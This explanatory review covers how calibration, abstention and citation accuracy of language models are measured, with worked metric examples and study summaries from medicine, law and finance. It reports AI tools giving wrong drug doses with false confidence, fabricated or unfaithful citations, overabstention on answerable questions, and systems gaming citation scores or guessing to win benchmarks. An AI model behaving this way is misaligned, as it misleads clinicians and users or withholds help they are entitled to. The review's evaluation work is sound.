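# Calibration, abstention and citation accuracy of language models in medicine, law and finance: what has been measured

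## What do calibration and abstention mean, and how are they scored?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. The answer reads fluently whether or not it is true, so people who use these models in medicine, law or finance want some indication of which answers to trust. Calibration and abstention both bear on this. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Abstention means declining to answer because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. Some papers, including the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also use the word for refusing harmful requests, which is a separate behavior with its own tests.

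Developers adapt general models to a profession mainly through fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a single product can use both. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as clinical notes or court opinions, to produce a specialist model. RAG leaves the model unchanged and adds a search step that fetches documents for it to answer from.

### A dose for a patient whose kidneys have failed

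A doctor must choose a dose of the antibiotic cefepime for a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has passed no urine for 24 hours. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can poison the nervous system. If a tool gives no answer, the doctor loses a few minutes checking a reference work or phoning a pharmacist, which is much less harmful than trusting a wrong dose.

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of six AI tools on this case and two paediatric ones between July and September 2025. They compared the doses the tools gave with their own consensus reading of the literature. Agreement, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. ChatGPT matched the literature half the time and acknowledged no uncertainty in any of its 18 responses. Claude acknowledged uncertainty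 in all 18, so the presence of a warning could not help a doctor pick out the wrong answers. It matched the literature 69% of the time, the same rate as Microsoft Copilot, which acknowledged uncertainty once.

Citation accuracy also varied separately from answer accuracy. Whenever ChatGPT cited sources for its doses, the sources existed, but half the doses did not agree with the literature. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found the reverse when it tested GPT-5 on the 2024 training examination for orthopaedic surgeons. The model did as well as senior trainees or better, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some attached to correct and well-reasoned answers. Evaluations therefore need separate measures of whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

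In the dosing study, Hambrick and colleagues classified a missing recommendation as discordant, so a tool that declined to name a dose received the same mark as one that named a toxic dose. Examinations are usually scored this way, but the convention makes little sense at the bedside. For a 10 kg toddler, Claude used correct-looking pharmacological equations to support a recommendation of 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, where the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. The investigators wrote that such a display "may be more dangerous than providing no answer at all", which is a reason not to score the two alike. Three cases are too few to rank the tools, and the versions tested are more than a year old, but the cases do show that a single reply can do well on some of accuracy, confidence, abstention and citation and badly on others.

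### Where the confidence score comes from

To score calibration, a researcher needs the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks could already supply both. They found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence therefore comes largely from outside researchers, who do not all obtain the confidence in the same way.

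One source is token probability, the probability that the model assigns internally to its answer. In a multiple-choice test this is straightforward. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of questions in 16 African languages and English, takes the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply and rescales them to add up to one. Because a model may favour a certain position in the list, Grimbly asks each question once for every rotation of the options and averages the effect out. A longer answer is harder. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks as the text grows, so researchers often take the geometric mean,

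$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is token number $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens.

A model's confidence score depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, changing only that text while keeping each answer and its verdict fixed. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed which confidence source looked better calibrated, by more than chance would explain.

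Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals. The researcher asks for a percentage with the answer, or shows the model its own answer afterwards and asks how certain it is. An ordinary user of a chat product can do the same, and usually has no other numerical measure of the model's confidence. But when Kim and Kang replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, the models' stated confidence barely changed.

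The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers. Language models normally pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Grimbly samples ten answers and takes the share that match the most common one. Testoni and Calixto's *Mind the Gap* (2025) also used ten responses to each of 1,810 clinical questions, and computed how widely they spread over the options, a quantity called semantic entropy. Across ten open models, this gave the best results of the methods compared, but it requires generating ten answers to each question.

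Agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign of correctness when the model repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models do better on such questions, but they can also repeat a mistake. In a side comparison on 50 questions, Ding found that neither agreement nor the model's stated confidence was clearly better, and could extract a usable confidence figure for only 39.

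### Calibration and its two usual scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definition on which later work on language models draws. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check this at every $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

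$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence.

In an invented example, two models each answer 20 questions and get 12 right. Model A gives ten answers at 95% confidence, of which 8 are right, and ten at 65%, of which 4 are right. The gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.25, and since each bin holds half the answers, its ECE is 0.20. Model B gives all 20 answers at 60% confidence, which matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.

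Model B gets a perfect ECE because it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this among the known defects of ECE: a model can push the error towards zero by always stating the average. The choice of bins also affects the result. Grimbly uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, while Testoni and Calixto use ten, so a small difference between the ECE values of two studies may mean nothing. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a bin with a large gap between confidence and accuracy. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, which for Model A is 0.25 and lies among its less confident answers.

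The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a model's expected score is best when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. For Model A, the sum is $8(0.05)^2 + 2(0.95)^2 + 4(0.35)^2 + 6(0.65)^2 = 4.85$, which divided by 20 gives 0.2425. For Model B, it is $12(0.4)^2 + 8(0.6)^2 = 4.80$, which divided by 20 gives 0.24.

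The two models' Brier scores are almost equal, but for different reasons. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell one outcome from another. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.24. Model A improves on that by 0.04 by separating a group of questions it mostly gets right from one it mostly gets wrong, but overstating its confidence in both groups worsens its score by 0.0425. Anyone who saw only the Brier scores would conclude that the models were interchangeable.

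### Discrimination, and why triage depends on it

What Model A has and Model B lacks is discrimination: its right answers tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half:

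$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} = \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model A has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs (8 right answers at 95% × 6 wrong answers at 65%). Another 40 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is $(48 + 20)/96$, or about 0.71. For Model B every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

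| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.20 | 0.2425 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model A after recalibration | 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last row shows the scores Model A would have if a developer replaced its 95% figures with 80% and its 65% figures with 40%. The calibration error disappears and the Brier score improves, but the AUROC does not change because the answers stay in the same order. No similar correction exists for Model B, which gives every answer the same confidence and so does not rank them. A developer can therefore often fix poor calibration using some questions with known answers, but fixing poor discrimination requires a better signal of which answers are correct.

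Real models can also have a high AUROC and poor calibration. Among those that Testoni and Calixto examined in detail on clinical questions, the small Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. For this reason, some researchers do not score calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC alone to compare stated confidence with agreement among samples, on the grounds that models often state confidence on a distorted scale and that agreement among a handful of samples is not a probability.

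Discrimination matters most for triage, where a system answers some questions itself and passes the rest to a person. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of wrong answers among those:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{Selective error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answered}}$$

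If Model A answers only when its confidence is 95%, its coverage falls to one half and its error rate falls from 40% to 20%. Changing the threshold can't produce a similar tradeoff for Model B. A threshold at or below 60% lets every answer through, while a higher one lets none through and leaves the selective error rate undefined. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports triage as the share of cases cleared automatically, the share of would-be errors caught for review, and the share of wrong decisions that escape review. In these terms, Model A clears half its cases, catches six of its eight errors and lets two escape.

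A more complex method does not necessarily improve discrimination. In the same work, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.851 when used directly on a balanced sample of 200 cases, and 0.783 after its output passed through a pipeline meant to combine several kinds of uncertainty. The margins of error are wide enough that the drop may be noise. Grimbly's results show how weak discrimination limits the number of questions a model can answer. On a translated general-knowledge test, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration brought the confidence figures closer to actual accuracy but did not change that share.

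Calibration comes back in when someone has to decide where the threshold should lie. Terven and colleagues use a simple payoff rule. For a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong answer costs $\tau$ and an abstention scores zero. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

so the system should answer when $p$ exceeds $\tau$ and otherwise abstain. Setting $\tau$ at 0.75 means that a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns. Model A then releases its ten confident answers and scores $8(0.25) - 2(0.75) = 0.5$, where answering all 20 would have scored −3. Model B, at 60%, withholds everything and scores zero. But raise $\tau$ to 0.85, as one might for a drug dose, and Model A's inflated figure does harm. Its stated 95% clears the bar although its real accuracy of 80% does not, and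 the same ten answers now score −0.5. Model B, still silent, does better. So triage needs discrimination before anything else, and it needs calibration too if people set the threshold by reading the confidence as a probability. (Conformal prediction and related methods set it from labelled examples instead.)

### Failed and false abstentions

A system can also abstain without any visible score, by replying that it does not know. The rate at which it abstains is nearly worthless as a measure on its own, because a model that declines half of all questions may be declining the right half, the wrong half or a random half. Two kinds of error therefore have to be counted separately. A failed abstention is an answer given when none is justified, and a false abstention is a refusal of a question the model could have answered correctly.

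To count failed and false abstentions, researchers must decide when a model should have abstained, and they use two standards. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) hold that a model should abstain when its answer would have been wrong. By that standard Model A, answering only at 95% confidence, makes two failed abstentions and four false ones, and decides correctly on 14 of 20 questions. Other tests judge by the question. A model should abstain, however much it knows, if the question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, or leaves out a necessary fact, as when a doctor asks for a weight-based dose without giving the weight.

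For tests of this type, Wen and colleagues arrange the possible results in five cells.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unanswerable question | (not possible) | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

With $N$ for the total of all five cells, the plain abstention rate and the two error rates that give it meaning are:

$$\text{Abstention rate} = \frac{N_3+N_5}{N}$$

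$$\text{False abstention rate} = \frac{N_3}{N_1+N_2+N_3} \qquad \text{Failed abstention rate} = \frac{N_4}{N_4+N_5}$$

Terms and their denominators vary between papers. In the survey, for instance, "abstention recall" is $N_5/(N_2+N_4+N_5)$, so wrong answers to answerable questions also lower it.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested current models and showed how much the separate count matters. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, each with an option to abstain, and asked each question in two versions. One version included the right answer. The other replaced it with another wrong option, so that only abstention was correct.

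| Model | Abstained, right answer present (false abstention) | Abstained, right answer removed | Answered, right answer removed (failed abstention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 97.9% |

ChatGPT Astra looks the most cautious, and it abstained more often than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol when the right answer was missing. But about 46% of its abstentions were on questions that included the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on roughly half the questions in both versions, and the difference of 2.5 percentage points could be chance, so its abstention rate is almost no help to a user in judging whether a valid answer existed. The abstention rates are somewhat uncertain because automated checks, rather than Arctic scientists, vetted the questions, and some abstentions may have been reasonable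 responses to flawed questions. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because each model received the same wording in both.

Older work could more safely overlook false abstention because models at the time seldom declined to answer without cause. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broad collection of abstention tests, therefore focuses on missed abstentions, though it also measures over-abstention.

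The cell $N_3$ counts every abstention on an answerable question, including those where the model would have answered wrongly and was right to abstain. To measure how many good answers are lost, a researcher has to know what the model would have said. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) makes that comparison for 13 models. Adding one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led to 272 new abstentions on questions that the reports did answer. In 76% of those cases, the model's earlier answer had scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for its match with the reference answer. Before the change, answers to the questions that the models later declined had averaged 0.70, and answers to those they continued to answer had averaged 0.75. This difference could be due to chance, so the added example did not make the models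 noticeably more selective about which questions they answered.

All of these counts depend on recognising an abstention. A reply such as "the report does not say, but the usual figure is 40%" contains both a refusal and an answer, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. *MARO* (2026), a test of retrieval systems on Korean policy reports, shows how much the classification of such replies can affect the results. One system cleanly refused all 10 unanswerable questions in a run, but also 18 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never cleanly refused; it mostly acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information. The second system handled unanswerable questions well if hedged replies count as abstentions, but failed on them if they count as answers. Using a model judge, a language model that grades the replies, does not settle the matter. On 80 responses to unanswerable questions,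 the judge agreed with human readers about what was a refusal in 45 cases, while a set of fixed rules agreed with them in 67.

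## How is citation accuracy tested?

A citation gives the reader a way to check an answer without relying on the model's confidence. That works only if the citation is sound, and a full test asks five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the source that the citation describes, with the right title, authors and date?
3. Does it support the claim attached to it?
4. Does every claim that needs a source have one?
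5. Did the model draw on the source when it wrote the answer, or attach it afterwards?

Software can usually check whether a cited source exists and matches its description. A person or another model has to judge whether the source supports the claim, because that depends on what the text means. Testing whether the model used the source requires an experiment on the model itself.

### Does the source exist, and is it the right one?

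Testing a web citation starts with requesting its address. A dead link may be fabricated, or it may point to a real page that has since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive held a copy and as fabricated if it didn't. They tested links from ten models' answers to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each model's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were counted as fabricated. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links counted as fabricated may have pointed to real pages that it never saved.

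The test covered search assistants, which run a search and answer from the results, and deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. The agents fabricated 10.7% of their links and the assistants 4.8%. But the agents' average covers only two systems with very different rates, 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

Dead links are also the easiest citation error to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

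A working link can still lead to a different work from the one the reference describes. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checks generated references field by field. Exact matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a model judge graded the rest. On a sample of 521 fields graded by the judge, it agreed with a human annotator 80.4% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. For example, it penalised references that gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published article's, while the annotator recognised the two as versions of the same work.

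### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to score automatically whether a language model's citations support its claims. A system receives a question and a large collection of passages, and must write an answer that cites passages sentence by sentence. ALCE then computes two scores:

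$$\text{Citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Take an invented answer with four claims and five citations.

| | Citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claim 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claim 4 | 0 | 0 |

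Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations support their claim, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Claim 4 lowers recall because it has no source, but it does not affect precision.

The exact rules are a little more complicated, because two passages may each supply half of a claim. ALCE therefore tests a claim $s$ against all its citations $C$ joined together. Let $\phi(\text{text}, s)$ equal 1 if the text implies the claim and 0 if it does not. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

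$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

which means that it does not support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim without it. A citation counts towards precision if it is not irrelevant and its claim has full support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this can be too hard on answers with many citations, and proposes a looser definition.

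Later benchmarks use the same metric names with different rules, so precision figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Suppose one of the citations for claim 3 supports half of it. Under ALCE, precision stays at 60% because the claim still lacks full support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark that accepts partial support, which would make precision 80%. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for partial support, which would make it 70%.

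Recall depends on which sentences count as claims. ALCE counts every sentence, on the grounds that nearly all sentences in its answers convey information that needs a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead uses a model judge to decide whether each uncited sentence makes a factual claim. An uncited factual claim scores zero for recall, but transitions and summaries of claims already cited do not count against the answer.

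Neither score measures truth. If a source is wrong, a model can repeat its error, cite it correctly and get full marks.

### How a system can raise one score at the expense of the other

A system can get high precision by citing very little. If the invented answer kept only the citation for claim 2, its precision would rise to 100% and its recall would fall to 25%. Citing everything raises recall and lowers precision. Suppose the search returns five passages, and each of the four claims has support in exactly one of them. A system that attached all five passages to every claim would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 4/20, or 20%. The reader would have to search five passages per claim to find the one that supports it. ALCE limits over-citation by allowing at most three citations per sentence.

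The first pattern appeared in a public competition for retrieval-augmented systems, supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 entries. One entry had a precision of 0.698, among the best, but a recall of only 0.445, which implies that it left about a third of its sentences uncited. The competition could not detect excessive citing because systems could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but graders read only the first to limit costs.

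Some benchmarks do not penalise individual uncited claims. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research reports, scores citations by the share of cited statements that their sources support. A report with no citations scores zero, but one with a single sound citation gets full marks, however many other claims it leaves uncited. The citation score is only a tenth of the report's total. Most comparable benchmarks are stricter. Of the twelve that Hwang and colleagues compare in detail, eight measure both precision and recall.

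A system can do well on both citation scores without being useful. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, the scores were almost perfect. They therefore also score fluency and correctness.

Optimising for an automatic score can also inflate it. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one question set, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 percentage points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

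### How reliable are the graders?

Human grading is the usual standard, but it is slow and expensive. ALCE replaces it with an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to predict whether one text implies another. This model matched human judgments 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect partial support, which lowers the precision scores it gives.

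Most newer benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Thakur and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such a judge with people. GPT-4o and people graded whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it. When people graded without seeing GPT-4o's grade, the two agreed on 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. On a separate set of topics, where people could see GPT-4o's grade first, agreement was 72%. Some of the increase may come from people deferring to GPT-4o's grade.

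Newer judges have mostly done better, but on smaller samples. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares a judge with two annotators on clinical claims backed by quotations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) makes the same comparison for citation failures in search assistants, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) makes it for assistants that search other media as well as text. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues had a judge classify citation errors in research reports. The table gives raw agreement where available and Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

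| Study | Judge | Material graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,742 sentence–passage pairs | 56% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claims in computer science reports | 69% (recall), 75% (precision) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences, six labels | 76%, κ = 0.62 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Several | 102 claims, stricter of two comparisons | 80–90% |
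| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 claim–quotation pairs | 89–91%, κ = 0.81–0.86 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 samples for each of five tasks | κ = 0.79–0.88 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the judges, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible grades. Human annotators also disagree with one another. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the κ between annotators was 0.71, not far above the judge's 0.62.

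The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number, because a lenient judge makes citations look better than they are. In the competition, people found no support in 35% of the pairs they graded from scratch, while GPT-4o found no support in only 18%. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested was also typically more lenient than experts. But in *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge was stricter than the annotators in every disagreement. Both annotators accepted all 30 of the pairs it had marked as fully supported, so a reader could trust its approvals more than its rejections.

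When the judge and a human grader disagree, the human may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 of the disputed pairs. Where the original graders had worked from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original grader 31%. Human graders had missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had accepted claims they seemed to know from memory. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because the passage was on the same theme.

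Adding a second model judge is a weak safeguard. On the disputed pairs graded from scratch, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o more closely (κ = 0.60) than the independent person did (κ = 0.29), which suggests that models grade in some similar ways. Model judges are safer for comparing systems than for checking a single citation, since GPT-4o and the human graders ranked the competing systems in a similar order despite disagreeing over individual pairs.

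Automated judges may agree less often with people who have specialist knowledge. Hwang and colleagues asked researchers to grade reports on questions close to their field, and then on questions they had written about topics they knew well. Their agreement with the judge on which of two reports had better citation recall fell from 63% to 53%. These rates come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the drop could be chance, but it is a reason to validate a judge with doctors or lawyers before using it in their fields.

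Exact-quote matching avoids these judgments. The system must supply a passage word for word, and software checks that the passage appears in the source. This takes little effort and catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may not prove the claim. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) found that small models reading company filings gave between 16 and 167 wrong answers per 1,000 that passed every check, mostly because they misread a unit or column. A quotation can also mislead out of context. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in 4% and 6% of the extracts that two research systems had copied from web pages.

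### What recent tests of search and research systems have found

The gap between a relevant source and a supporting one is large. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A model judge made the last two decisions. The results for seven of the models were:

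| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations almost always linked to working, relevant pages, but fewer than half supported the claims they were cited for. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so a newer version is not necessarily better at citing. Developers have since released newer models.

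The support figures may be somewhat too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also had to fail any claim it was unsure about. Both rules applied to every model, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute figures.

Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations supported their claims less often when the models could make more tool calls, such as searches. With a limit of two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims, compared with 46% at ten calls and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80% to 58%. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are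 harder to support.

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source deep-research systems to find where such errors arise. In these systems, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each sampled sentence, a judge checked whether the material the agent received supported it and whether the agent had passed on the right citations. On 20 research tasks, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that wrote research notes from many documents made mistakes in 71%.

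In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of those errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, the statement matched the material, but the orchestrator had dropped or shortened the list of citations, or had relied on notes that had none. A low recall score can therefore result from missing citations as well as invented claims. Some of these errors are fairly easy to prevent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited notes, or giving it the original extracts instead of notes, raised recall by about 5 percentage points.

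### When a correct citation is not a faithful one

Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the answer from memory, then finds and cites a retrieved document that says the same thing. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but it is not faithful because the document did not influence the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper defines a faithful citation as one that points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and causally influenced it.

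Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues tested one in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a search tool then added the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one question set, its citation recall was 27%, compared with 74% when the model saw the passages first. So adding sources afterwards often produces unsupported citations too. Readers cannot tell a correct citation added this way from a citation to a passage the model used to write its answer.

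Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations in a system that does see the documents before answering. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, and first had it answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without any context to the end of a different document, and asked the question again with the altered document among the sources. The phrase alone doesn't support an answer, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it.

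The model repeated its original statement in about two thirds of cases, which made a comparison possible. In these cases, it cited the document containing the phrase for that statement 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The model therefore often seems to have chosen its citations by matching words.

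This is indirect evidence about where the answers came from. Instead of answering from memory, the model may have taken a fact from the right document and then cited the wrong one. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2024. A more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues propose but did not run, would change the fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. This matters wherever documents are updated. When a hospital replaces a guideline, for example, the answers need to follow the new text, and a correct citation to the old guideline does not show that they will.

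## Why do general-purpose models answer when they should abstain, and how often do they?

General-purpose models often guess when they have neither a sound source nor a reliable memory of the answer, though they ought to decline. In the influential paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because developers train and select them on tests that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) added experiments on more recent models. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

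### Where the guesses come from

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, already leads to wrong answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. A model that has never seen the date can still produce a plausible one because it has learned what birthdays look like.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate after this stage will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed. The bound holds even if the training data contain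 no errors and include many examples of people saying "I don't know". A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

Later stages of training could teach the model to abstain when it is unsure. The usual scoring works against that. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, then

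$$E[\text{answer}] = p \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

so answering pays whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday beats admitting ignorance. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

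Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the 2026 experiments, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5 mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5 mini declined most of the rest. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which indicates that GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

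The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but showing that the tests caused models to guess would also require evidence about how developers train and choose their models.

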